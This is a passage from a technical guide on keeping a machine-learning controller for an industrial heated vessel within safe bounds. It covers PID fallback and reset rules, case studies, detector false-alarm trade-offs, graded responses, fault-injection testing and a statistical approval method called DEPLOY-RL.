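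The engineers choose 60 minutes for that period, based on how quickly the process settles. By the vessel's heat balance, a deviation shrinks by about 6.7% of its size per minute while the valve is held still, which corresponds to a time constant of 15 minutes. After four time constants, or 60 minutes, less than 2% of the original deviation remains.

Frequent switching can be harmful even when both controllers are sound, as the wheeled robot with two fallbacks showed. The dwell time may delay a return to the model, but it must never delay a switch away from the model or a safety trip.

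The vessel stays on PID until somebody resets it by hand, even after a quiet hour. Without this rule, an attacker's replacement model would regain control of the valve automatically, before anyone knew the cause of the mismatch. The reset should require the person named in the table to record a reason. Because an attacker can trigger fallbacks on purpose, that person should also see how many there have been that week.

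Before the reset, the model runs for an hour with its output disconnected, and the engineers compare its commands with those of the PID controller. If the two differ by more than 5 percentage points in steady conditions, the model stays disconnected. A model that stores past valve positions must receive the actual positions during this hour, because its own commands don't reach the valve.

The transfer back can be gradual, with the PLC shifting the weighting from the PID command to the model's over one minute. If the PID command is 40% and the model's is 44%, the valve opens by less than 0.1 percentage points per second. If anything goes wrong in that minute, the monitor cancels the transfer and the 60 minutes start again.

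### Google's data centres

The best-known early example of such an arrangement is the cooling system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in August 2018. It directly applied the kind of settings that an earlier version had only recommended to data-centre operators. Every five minutes, software in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient combination that met the safety constraints. It discarded settings whose predicted effect was too uncertain.

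The software checked each chosen setting against limits that the operators had defined. The data centre's local control system then checked it again against its own limits, so a fault in the cloud could not by itself push the cooling outside them. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and the local system then returned smoothly to its conventional rules. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, even though this meant smaller savings.

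DeepMind reported that savings rose from about 12% to about 30% in the first months. In 2022, DeepMind and Google described further trials with the building-controls company Trane at two other facilities, where the savings were about 9% and 13%. These savings figures don't show how often the local checks rejected a setting or how well the fallback worked. The five-minute interval suits large cooling systems better than the vessel, which could reach its trip in half that time.

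### A fusion device that fixes the mode before each run

Switching during operation is not always practical. EXL-50U, an experimental fusion device in China, uses magnetic coils to hold a hot plasma in place for about a second at a time. Its control system can run either conventional PID controllers or a trained neural network, according to *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Operators choose the mode before each discharge, and it stays fixed during the flat-top, the phase in which the plasma current is meant to be steady.

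In AI mode, the PID controllers start the discharge and hand over to the network over 10 milliseconds, or ten control cycles. In one run, the network took control 300 milliseconds after the start and kept it for 650 milliseconds. It calculated each command in 0.056 milliseconds on average and 0.413 at worst, within the 1-millisecond cycle. That is still too slow for the coils that stop the plasma from drifting up or down, so a fast PID loop controlled those throughout.

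Fixing the mode means fewer things can go wrong during a run, and the team can check everything beforehand. The experiment provides little evidence about recovering from a bad model, because the smooth transition was from PID to the network. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the network has no hard safety guarantees and that the device needs a fallback PID controller and interlocks. They also found that a network trained for one plasma configuration could not fully sustain another.

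A batch plant could copy part of this. Its engineers could check the hashes, run the known-answer tests and choose the controller before each batch, and approve the model separately for each product. The vessel runs continuously, so it has no such pauses. A fault can still cause harm during a batch that lasts hours, so a batch plant's monitor must still be able to switch to PID mid-batch.

### A simulated grid that reverts for a single step

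At the other extreme, a controller can switch between its model and its fallback up to ten times a second. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) simulated a power grid with 48 generators whose output a trained model adjusts every 0.1 seconds. One check predicts whether the new settings would overload a power line. Another predicts the grid's frequency over the next second and rejects settings that would make it fall too low or change too fast. If either check fails, a conventional PID controller sets the generators for that step, and the model can regain control at the next step.

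In the main test, 30% of the grid's generators had lost most of their inertia, which is the resistance of heavy spinning generators to a change in frequency. The fallback took over in 0.78% of the steps. Shamseldein then varied the inertia. With the original generators, which should make the grid easier to control, the fallback took over in 99.9%.

The paper's explanation is that the model had learned on the low-inertia grid. But the training data covered inertia values from 3 to 8 seconds, which includes the original grid's value of about 5.2 seconds. A separately retrained version also needed the fallback in 95% to 100% of steps at every control interval tested, so something other than unfamiliar inertia may be involved.

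The frequency stayed near 60 hertz in all these tests, but this is weak evidence that the fallback works, because the simulation forces supply and demand to balance at every step whichever controller is active. It is also doubtful that the model has an advantage over the conventional controller, which already kept the grid close to its target. The conventional controller's average generation cost was about 2% lower than the model's, although costs varied far more than that between runs.

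Falling back for a single step makes sense when rejected commands are rare. The system should count rejections, because if it rejects 999 commands in 1,000, it is running almost entirely on its fallback, and the operators should know. The vessel's limit of ten corrections a minute serves this purpose. A person can't approve every return to the model at ten steps a second, so a fast controller could return automatically after isolated rejections and require a manual reset once the count reaches its limit.

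### Readiness for manual operation

Manual control appears in many plans as the last resort before a shutdown, but few plants seem sure that it would work. According to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, an industry coalition warned on 17 November that only 15% of respondents to a survey could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The coalition took the figure from the State of ICS/OT Security Survey, which SANS (2026), a cybersecurity training organisation, had presented a week earlier. (ICS stands for industrial control systems.)

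Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central SCADA or distributed control. Of these, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially and 40% did not know, so the 85% who did not report full capability would not necessarily fail.

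The large share of "don't know" answers may partly reflect who responded. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, calls them industrial security professionals. In the previous year's survey, the four most common roles were all in security. A security analyst may well not know whether the night shift can run a boiler by hand. Seven vendors also sponsored the 2026 survey, and several sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

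In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. This older figure looks much better, but the difference doesn't show a decline, because having such a plan is much easier than producing safely by hand for over two days.

Two days may also be too short a target. Hinton reports that in 31% of the ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey, the facility or system was down for 8 to 30 days, and in another 11% for one to three months. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) found that 19% of incidents took more than a month to fix.

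A plant that loses only its embedded model shouldn't have to switch to manual operation, because the PID controller takes over at the vessel and the screens and alarms keep working. The survey matters for the last rows of the trigger table, where nobody can trust the PLC, and for any plant that has replaced manual work with a model and has no conventional controller to go back to. After several years of AI control, newer staff at a plant like ENEOS's may never have adjusted the valves by hand.

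For the vessel, the engineers can estimate the work involved. Suppose an operator with a local thermometer can set the valve to within 5 percentage points of the right opening. The liquid then drifts by at most 0.5 °C per minute while the inflow is steady, so the operator must check it every ten minutes to keep it between 75 and 85 °C. That makes 288 checks in 48 hours and 1,152 in eight days. The safety system has to stay in service throughout, because the vessel could overheat if the operator misses one check after the inflow drops.

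The people who would do this work often don't take part in rehearsals. Only 58% of the security leaders in a separate, smaller SANS survey said plant managers and frontline staff must attend their incident exercises, according to Zorz. Among the practitioners, 68% said losing one or two key people would delay the response or put it at severe risk. The vessel's engineers therefore plan for manual operation only on shifts with two trained operators, and for no longer than 48 hours. Otherwise, they shut off the heating, which loses production but needs no one at the valve.

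## Weighing false alarms against missed faults

Every needless fallback wastes resources, even if only some steam and an engineer's time. A less sensitive monitor would cause fewer needless fallbacks but miss more real faults. The right balance depends mainly on how rare faults are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### One detector, one check an hour

Suppose a detector checks the vessel's model for faulty behaviour, and the monitor switches to the fallback whenever the detector raises an alarm. The engineers assume that:

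- the detector makes one check an hour, or 8,760 a year;
- four real faults occur each year, and the detector has one chance to catch each;
- its sensitivity, the share of real faults it detects, is 95%;
- its false-positive rate, the share of fault-free checks that raise an alarm, is 0.1%.

In an average year, the detector then causes

4 × 0.95 = 3.8 true trips and 8,756 × 0.001 = 8.8 false trips.

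Only 3.8 of the 12.6 fallbacks, or about 30%, are warranted. The detector is right in 99.9% of fault-free checks, but a fault is present in only 1 of every 2,190 checks (the base rate), so false alarms outnumber real faults.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same effect in computer security. In its example, a small office network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms. The share of real alarms can be even lower in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites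 a large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

A false-positive rate means little unless the engineers also know how often the detector runs. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, points out that a 0.1% rate produces about three false alarms a day if a detector runs every 30 seconds. At the vessel, that would mean a false alarm every 8.3 hours on average. If each one switched the valve to the PID controller for an eight-hour shift, the model would control the valve only about half the time. To get back to 8.8 false trips a year, the engineers would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 120,000.

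More frequent checks give the detector more chances to catch a lasting fault, but each extra check helps less than an independent one would, because a detector that misses a fault at noon will probably miss it again 30 seconds later.

### Two detectors

Now the engineers add a second detector with the same figures, whose errors are independent of the first one's. The monitor can wait until both raise an alarm, which gives

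8,756 × 0.001² = 0.01 false trips and 4 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.39 missed faults a year.

Or it can act on an alarm from either, which gives

8,756 × (1 − 0.999²) = 17.5 false trips and 4 × 0.05² = 0.01 missed faults.

Suppose a missed fault costs $200,000 in spoiled product and damaged equipment. A false trip costs $2,000 if the PID controller takes over and $20,000 if the only fallback is a shutdown. With one detector and the cheaper fallback, the yearly cost is

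0.2 × $200,000 + 8.8 × $2,000 ≈ $57,500.

| Rule | False trips a year | Missed faults a year | Yearly cost if a false trip costs $2,000 | Yearly cost if a false trip costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 8.8 | 0.20 | $57,500 | $215,000 |
| Both must agree | 0.01 | 0.39 | $78,000 | $78,000 |
| Either is enough | 17.5 | 0.01 | $37,000 | $352,000 |

Acting on either alarm is best when a false trip costs less than about $4,300, and waiting for both is best when it costs more. If the two detectors are equally good, the cost of using just one is always halfway between the costs of those two options, so a single detector is cheapest only if the second is expensive to buy and maintain.

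Kenexis warns that some managers like the two-must-agree rule because it is cheap and rarely trips needlessly, but don't know that it fails twice as often as a single device. In the table, missed faults also nearly double, from 0.20 to 0.39.

The table also shows why a good fallback is worth building. A working PID controller reduces the cost of a false trip from $20,000 to $2,000, so the plant can afford the more sensitive rule. The lowest yearly cost falls from $78,000 to $37,000, and the plant misses one fault every 100 years instead of one every two and a half years.

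Safety engineers often install three devices and act when any two agree. With three independent detectors, this rule would give about 0.03 false trips and 0.03 missed faults a year, at a cost of roughly $6,000 in either case. That is three times as many false trips as with two detectors that must agree, and three times as many missed faults as with two that can each act alone. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* gives the same ratios for switches. The third detector is very good value if it is independent of the other two.

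### Detectors that share a sensor

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital controls in nuclear plants, attributes such failures to a cause and a coupling factor through which that cause reaches several components. If the vessel's two detectors share a temperature sensor, that sensor is the coupling factor.

Even a moderate correlation between failures makes joint failure much more likely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers two steps of an AI system that each fail 5% of the time. If they were independent, both would fail together in 0.25% of cases. With the correlation measured in that system, both fail together in 1.67% of cases, 6.7 times as often. If the vessel's detectors were correlated to the same degree, acting on either alarm would miss one fault every 15 years instead of one every 100.

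A broken shared sensor changes the calculation far more. Suppose the 95% sensitivity comes from tests with a working sensor, but one of the four yearly faults is in the sensor and neither detector can detect it. The plant then misses 1.01 faults a year instead of 0.01. With false trips at $2,000, the cost of acting on either alarm rises from $37,000 to about $237,000.

Detectors can also raise false alarms together, for instance after an electrical disturbance. Engineers account for this with a beta factor, the share of a device's failures that affect all similar devices at once. According to the formulas in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020), two devices that must agree still produce false trips at roughly beta times the rate of one device. With a beta of 10%, the vessel would have about 0.9 false trips a year under this rule, 100 times as many as if false alarms were independent.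 At $20,000 each, these trips would raise the yearly cost from $78,000 to about $96,000.

It therefore helps to choose detectors that measure different things. Blakely tested 11 detectors on data from a real liquid-sodium test loop. One detector, which measured how fast readings change, could not distinguish a constant offset from normal data. It also rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because healthy readings always fluctuate a little. A detector that compared readings with their usual pattern identified the frozen sensors perfectly. At the vessel, the heat balance and the comparison with the safety sensor similarly complement each other.

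### Why injuries do not belong in the sum

The $200,000 covers product and equipment. The engineers could add a price for injuries, but then an expensive enough shutdown would justify a greater risk to people. When a false trip costs $20,000, waiting for both detectors instead of acting on either saves $274,000 a year and increases missed faults from 0.01 to 0.39. If some of those faults could scald an operator, the company would be saving money at the operator's risk. The price of an injury would also be a guess, multiplied by a very small and uncertain probability, so anyone could get the answer they wanted by changing the guess.

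The engineers should therefore set the safety target first and compare costs only among designs that meet it. If the plant relies on the monitor for the full tenfold risk reduction, the monitor may miss at most one dangerous fault in ten. Two detectors that must agree, each with 95% sensitivity, miss 9.75% of dangerous faults and barely pass. If their sensitivity in service is 94%, they miss 11.6% and fail, however much money the rule would save. If the plant claims no risk reduction for the monitor because the safety instrumented system meets the target alone, the engineers can choose the cheapest rule.

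False trips can affect safety too. Ye points out that staff may bypass a protective function that they no longer trust, and that every restart is another chance for human error. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips for each safety function. Ye considers limiting false trips secondary to the function's main purpose, which is to work when there is a real demand.

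### Tight limits and frequent checks

The same conflict arises with limits on the process. Suppose the vessel's highest temperature in each hour of normal running averages 82 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and a normal distribution. The model would then lose control needlessly about this often:

| Switch limit | False trips a year |
|---|---|
| 90.5 °C | Practically none |
| 87 °C | 4 |
| 86 °C | 34 |
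| 85 °C | 200 |

Lowering the limit to 86 °C would give the fallback up to 45 seconds more, but at 90.5 °C the margin below the trip already covers the worst case. At $2,000 each, the extra false trips would cost about $67,000 a year. Real temperatures often have more extreme peaks than a normal distribution predicts, so the engineers should count those peaks in the plant's records before relying on such a table.

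Frequent checks also take up processor time. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, which matter more when the AI takes an active part in control. A check can delay a command even if it adds little to the average load. Suppose the vessel's model needs 600 milliseconds of each one-second cycle, and an hourly set of known-answer tests takes 500 milliseconds. The tests use only 0.014% of the processor's time, but the valve command arrives 100 milliseconds late in the cycle when they run. If the tests blocked the model for three seconds, the PLC would receive no valid output and switch to PID, so the check would cause a false trip. The device can avoid both problems by running the tests in ten pieces of 50 milliseconds, one per cycle.

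The adaptive drift threshold developed by Lu and colleagues needs up to three times the usual computation while it compares three versions of the model. A processor that normally uses 40% of its capacity for this work would then need 120%. In Blakely's tests, one detector designed to learn which readings influence which could not finish training on 20 signals within 30 minutes, while a similar one took 50 seconds. But the neural detectors took about as long as the classical statistical ones to score new data, so computing time is not a general reason to avoid them.

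### Detectors that an engineer can verify

A stronger reason to prefer simple detectors is that engineers can check them. Anyone on the vessel's staff can recalculate the 90.5 °C limit or work out from the heat balance why an alarm sounded. A neural detector would be another trained model that needs its own manifest, tests and drift monitoring, so engineers should add one only if it demonstrably finds faults the simple methods miss.

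On Blakely's sodium loop, it would have failed that test. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best classical detector flagged practically every disturbed reading for seven of nine kinds of disturbance. The best neural detector never flagged more than about 12% of disturbed readings. No detector in the comparison caught an attacker who replayed old readings. A plain limit alarm raised no false alarms, but it typically missed all but the most severe disturbances, and it flagged only about 11% of the readings in those.

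The results also show that a sensitivity figure measured on one system may not hold on another. For a slow sensor drift with dropouts, the best neural detector flagged all the disturbed readings on a simulated chemical process but only 10% on the sodium loop. For an oscillating flow, the best classical detector's sensitivity fell from 100% on the simulated process to 6% on the loop. If the vessel's engineers took their 95% sensitivity from a simulator, the cost table could be badly wrong.

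Blakely added artificial disturbances to recorded data, and the loop ran almost entirely in a steady state. He expects learned detectors to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products. The rates are also measured per reading, so a detector that flags only 10% of the readings during a disturbance may still notice it.

Better prediction does not guarantee better alarms either. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a case study of one detector for industrial control systems, found that predicting normal behaviour more accurately did not necessarily separate attacks from it more clearly. A detector that ranked suspicious data better could still have a badly set alarm threshold. Engineers should therefore compare detectors at the false-alarm rate the plant will accept.

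### Automatic action or operator confirmation

An operator could confirm each alarm before the monitor acts. Suppose the operator correctly rejects 90% of the single detector's false alarms but also wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. The plant then has 0.88 false trips and 0.58 missed faults a year. If each false trip costs $20,000, confirmation reduces the yearly cost from $215,000 to about $134,000. If each costs $2,000, confirmation raises the yearly cost from $57,500 to about $118,000.

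Those error rates may be optimistic. About 70% of the alarms are false, so an operator who has just seen several false alarms will tend to reject the next one. Digital Refining notes that if a plant counts an alarm as a layer of protection, its calculations must include the chance that the operator fails to respond adequately. Some plants use an unrealistic figure for this chance, especially where operators receive more alarms than they can manage.

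Confirmation is only an option where the response can wait, which rules it out for the vessel's temperature limit.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

ISA-18.2 is the main American standard for alarm management in process plants. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued it in 2009, updated it in 2016 and has since started on a third edition. The second edition of its international counterpart, IEC 62682, came out in 2022 (IEC, 2022). ISA-18.2 counts as recognised good engineering practice, so US safety bodies use it as a benchmark when they investigate accidents.

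The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from these standards and from EEMUA 191, a British guide:

| Measure, per operator console | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in steady operation | About 1 alarm every ten minutes |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood (more than 10 alarms in ten minutes) | Under 1% |
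| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess each problem, correct it and see the process recover. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering lists this rate, about 150 alarms a day, as likely to be acceptable and about 300 a day as the "maximum manageable". An operator may be able to cope with ten simple alarms in ten minutes, but only briefly. These targets apply to large plants with a central control room, so smaller plants may have to adjust them.

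The vessel's 8.8 false trips a year would use very little of such a budget. But 50 detectors in one plant, each with three false alarms a day, would use almost all of a day's budget and leave little room for alarms from the process itself. Drift alarms also take longer than ten minutes to investigate. If each takes two hours, three a day will occupy most of a shift.

Not all of these messages have to go to the operator. The IChemE Safety Centre defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires operator action. An engineer needs to look at a slow rise in the valve opening within days, so it belongs in the engineer's daily report. The monitor should also group messages with the same cause. A failed temperature sensor at the vessel could trigger the sensor comparison, the heat balance, the CUSUM and the switch to PID within minutes. The operator needs one alarm reporting that PID has taken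 over because the sensor readings differ, and the other messages can go in the log.

### Graded responses

So far, the monitor has had only two possible responses, doing nothing or taking control away from the model. Intermediate responses make a false alarm less disruptive and still give some protection against a real fault.

| Response | Example of a trigger at the vessel | What happens |
|---|---|---|
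| Log | The PLC corrects a single command | An engineer reviews the entry later |
| Alarm | The drift detector exceeds its threshold | Someone investigates within the shift |
| Reduced authority | One of the two hourly detectors reports a fault | The PLC limits the valve to 45% open |
| Fallback | Both hourly detectors report a fault, or the liquid reaches 90.5 °C | The PID controller takes over |

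The 45% cap restricts the model without disturbing normal running, which needs an opening of about 40%, or 44% in a cold winter. At the usual inflow and inlet temperature, a 45% opening can't heat the liquid above about 87.5 °C, whatever the model does or the temperature sensor shows. That temperature may spoil some product, but it is below the switch limit. If the inflow drops, the liquid can get hotter, so the temperature limits have to remain active.

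Suppose a false alarm from one detector now costs $500 for an engineer's visit, and a real fault that only one detector catches costs $20,000 in spoiled product before the engineer steps in. Each year, there are 17.5 false alarms of this kind and 0.38 such faults. Neither detector catches another 0.01 faults, and the two agree on a false alarm 0.01 times. Even with a shutdown as the fallback, the yearly cost is

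17.5 × $500 + 0.38 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $200,000 + 0.01 × $20,000 ≈ $18,500.

The best all-or-nothing rule for the two detectors costs $78,000 with the same fallback. The saving depends on the cap containing the fault. If it doesn't, and those 0.38 faults cost the full $200,000 each, the total rises to about $87,000 and the graded response costs more than waiting for both detectors.

Bansal and colleagues tested a graded response in a driving simulator. The car's model failed to notice an obstacle that was close to its lane but not in the way. With a safety layer that could only make an emergency stop, the car finished 1 of 10 runs. With a version that could also just release the throttle, it finished 7 of 10. The car had no collisions with either version. The simulation ended a run whenever the car stopped completely, so it exaggerates the disadvantage of emergency stops. The milder version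 also relied on the model's own software to find the lane markings, which they acknowledge makes the system less safe if the software gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. The vessel's monitor should therefore choose its response using its own measurements and not the model's outputs.

Each intermediate response also needs a time limit. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as a middle option between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all. At the vessel, the eight-hour limit for an unexplained drift alarm should also apply to any reduction in the model's authority. Otherwise, a model with a real fault could run under the 45% cap for months.

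## Testing the bounds and keeping them valid

The vessel's bounds depend on figures that may be wrong or go out of date, such as the 4 seconds the valve takes to close and the 95% of faults the detectors catch. The engineers therefore have to test the bounds before the model controls the valve, and repeat the tests for as long as the model controls it.

### Six steps to full authority

CISA and its partners advise operators to begin on equipment built for testing, with quick, simplified tests. More realistic tests follow, including hardware in the loop, in which the real control devices run a simulated process. Only after sufficient testing of this kind should the AI move to the production system. For the vessel, the sequence could look like this:

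| Step | What happens | What the engineers must show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | The model and the monitor receive past readings | The records cover summer, winter, start-ups and cleaning, and contain no known faults or attacks |
| 2. Simulation | The model controls a simulated vessel | In replay, the engineers can explain every large difference from the recorded valve position, and false alarms are as rare as planned |
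| 3. Hardware in the loop | The real PLC, monitor and model device control the simulated vessel | The simulation reproduces recorded heating and cooling, and the fallback keeps the liquid below 95 °C after every simulated model error |
| 4. Running beside the PID controller | The model receives live readings, but its output is disconnected | The devices pass all fault tests, and every command arrives on time |
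| 5. Limited authority | The model may set the valve between 35% and 45% | For three months, including cold weather, the model stays within 5 percentage points of the PID controller in steady conditions. The fallback works on the real vessel, with the assumed delay and overshoot |
| 6. Full authority | The model may use the full range up to the 70% cap | The model runs for a month without an unexplained fallback, and every shift has practised switching it off |

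Replay takes few resources, but it can't show the consequences of a bad command. In the "advisor mode" of *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025), a controller gives advice at each moment of a real production batch, and the next reading always comes from the historical record. Suppose the vessel's model keeps outputting a 60% valve opening. The replayed temperature stays at 80 °C because the valve was 40% open that day. On the real vessel, a 60% opening would start warming the liquid by 2 °C per minute. Running the model beside the PID controller has the same weakness. Statistical methods can estimate from old data how a new controller would have performed, but *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls them underexplored in this field.

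A simulation does show the consequences if it resembles the plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a team that calibrated its simulation with real data, then compared a learned controller with a rule-based one, first in simulation and then on the real system. The team also controlled conditions such as heat demand during the real tests. The vessel's engineers should likewise compare the model with the PID controller at the same inflow and inlet temperature, because mild weather could otherwise make either one look better.

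*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes that live control of data-centre cooling begin under supervision on a non-critical part of the equipment. The vessel has no such part, so its engineers restrict the valve's range instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires monitoring and rollback (the return to the earlier controller) to be tested before full deployment. For the vessel, these tests should come before the new controller is given limited authority, because even a 45% opening can overheat the liquid if the inflow drops.

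Control Global reports that the team at ENEOS's distillation column went back to training whenever the model's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. The 35-day trial ran in January and February, so it could not show how the model would perform in summer. Over the following year, the model handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. A plant that commissions a model in winter should plan another review for the model's first summer.

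### Faults to inject

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a signal or component and observing the response. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing AI that controls physical machines, specifies each test by the type of fault, the operation that produces it, its exact settings and the random seeds, so that others can repeat it. So engineers who want to test a frozen sensor have to specify the frozen value, the valve position, the inflow and the duration.

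| Fault | How to inject it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | Repeat the control sensor's last reading | Alarm within ten minutes, and PID within 3 seconds if the two sensors differ by more than 1.5 °C |
| Slow bias | Subtract another 0.1 °C from the control sensor's reading every hour | PID, using the safety sensor, before the bias exceeds 2 °C |
| Late output | Delay each command by 0.1 seconds more than the last | PID before a command more than 3 seconds old reaches the valve |
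| Wrong model file | Load the signed model for the larger vessel next door | The device refuses the file, or PID takes over within 1 second of the hash check |
| Lost attestation | Disconnect the attestation server for 25 hours | The device accepts no updates, and PID takes over after 24 hours |
| Failed monitor | Stop the monitor's program | PID within 3 seconds, and the safety trip still works |

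The late-output test can reveal a flaw in a timer that checks only for missing commands. If the delay grows slowly, a command still arrives about once a second, so the timer never runs out. Each command needs a time stamp, and the PLC has to treat an old command as missing. *FaultGene* (2026), which tests self-driving software on real computing hardware, applies a similar rule to camera and other sensor data that arrive too late. It also flips individual bits in the processors to imitate memory errors.

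The engineers can test the bounds without finding an input that makes the model fail. Bansal and colleagues recorded a driving model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the way, so every safety design they compared faced the same error. For the vessel, the engineers could record the model's commands while the heating surface is dirty and replay them on a simulated vessel whose heating surface is clean.

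They should also run the same tests without a fault and count the false trips. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) reports a forecasting model's error on clean data separately from its error in the worst of eight sensor-fault scenarios, because a single average could hide a weakness in either.

The number of tests needed depends on the risk reduction claimed. For a tenfold reduction, a monitor can miss at most one dangerous fault in ten. A monitor that misses more than that has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 tests in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The 29 faults must differ from each other and resemble those that could really occur, because detecting one easy fault 29 times is little evidence that the monitor would detect others.

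### Three of the tests on the vessel

**Frozen sensor.** The engineers freeze the reading at 79 °C, and the model holds the valve at 45%, so the liquid warms by about 0.5 °C per minute. After about three minutes, the liquid is at 80.5 °C, the sensors differ by 1.5 °C, and the PID controller takes over. The engineers then freeze the reading at 80 °C with the valve at 40%. The liquid stays at 80 °C, so the sensors agree, and only the alarm for an unchanging reading can reveal the fault. If the engineers ran only the first test, they would not notice that someone had disabled this alarm.

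**Slow bias.** The model keeps the falsified reading at 80 °C, so the liquid warms by 0.1 °C per hour. Two healthy sensors can already differ by 0.5 °C, so the comparison should respond when the bias is between 1 and 2 °C, after 10 to 20 hours. By then the liquid is at most about 82 °C, well within the normal range.

*Physical AI* recommends testing safeguards both individually and together, because one shared failure can defeat several of them. Suppose a technician has calibrated both sensors with the same faulty instrument, so they agree with each other but read low. The heat balance has to tolerate a mismatch of 5 percentage points, so it doesn't detect the error until both sensors read 7.5 °C low. If the heating runs away at that point, the safety system trips at a true temperature of 102.5 °C and the liquid peaks at 108.5 °C. The vessel still passes, but with a margin of 1.5 °C instead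 of 9 °C. The engineers should calibrate the two sensors with different instruments.

**Failed monitor.** The monitor sends the PLC a signal every second to confirm that it is running. When the engineers stop the monitor's program, the PLC should switch to PID after 3 seconds, during which the liquid can warm by at most 0.3 °C. The harder test is to stop only the part that checks temperatures. If another part keeps sending the signal, the PLC doesn't switch. With the model holding the valve at 70%, the liquid reaches 95 °C in about six minutes unless an operator acts on the alarm at 87 °C. The safety system must then keep the peak at or below 101 °C. Even if it does, the engineers should change the program so that it sends the signal only after completing its checks.

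### DEPLOY-RL: a statistical test for approval

Before a controller gets any authority, somebody has to judge whether its test results are good enough. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with three outcomes: deploy the controller, reject it, or abstain, which leaves a conventional controller in place.

The plant first writes a "deployment contract" that lists the conditions the controller must handle and how often each occurs. In the tests, 70% of the scenarios were normal and 30% were stressful, with problems such as sensor noise, delays and drift. A score combines broken limits, performance in the worst cases and recovery time. A controller fails a scenario if its score is below 0.8, and counts as unsafe if it fails more than 5% of the scenarios.

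The method then simulates the controller mainly in conditions where it is close to failing and where the result could change the decision. This took about 152 runs, compared with 280 and 320 for two alternatives. A small neural network uses the results to predict a risk, p.

Because this prediction may be too optimistic, the method adds a margin, q. It calculates q from 500 other controllers that fresh simulations have already classified as safe or unsafe. The error for a safe controller is zero, and the error for an unsafe one is 1 − p. The margin is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, so about 90% of them are no larger than q. The rule is then:

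- deploy if p + q is at most 0.05;
- reject if p is above 0.05;
- abstain otherwise.

For example, if q is 0.02, a controller with a p of 0.01 is acceptable, one with a p of 0.04 leads to an abstention, and one with a p of 0.08 fails.

If the new controller comes from the same population as the 500, its error is equally likely to take any rank among theirs, so it exceeds q at most 10% of the time. An unsafe controller can be approved only if its p is 0.05 or less, which makes its error at least 0.95, far above q. The probability that a controller is both unsafe and approved is therefore at most 10%.

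This guarantee still allows more than 10% of approved controllers to be unsafe. If the method approved half of all controllers, up to a fifth of those approved could be unsafe. The guarantee also applies to controllers on average, whereas a plant has just one. That one may be the best of several that a vendor trained, and choosing it that way breaks the assumption that it resembles the other 500.

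Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant often used as a benchmark. On average, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline. The method reached a decision to approve or reject for 88.6% of the controllers, compared with 79.8%. Of the ordinary PID controllers approved, 22.3% were unsafe, so a conventional fallback also has to pass tests under the contract's conditions.

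The guarantee no longer holds when the plant operates outside the specified conditions. All 500 known results come from those conditions, so they don't show how often the neural network underestimates the risk elsewhere. When the real conditions differed from the specified ones by 10%, unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% they rose to 19.4%. Repeated recalibration reduced the rate at 30% to 9.2%.

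If the vessel's contract covers incoming liquid from 14 to 20 °C and a new supplier delivers it at 8 °C, the approval no longer applies, even if the model still seems to work. The monitor should check the liquid's temperature against the contract's range and, when it falls outside, switch to PID until the engineers have repeated the tests. All the results come from simulations, and Jang and colleagues advise plants to check the simulation against the real process and to run the controller at first without letting it act on the process.

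### Testing the fallback in service

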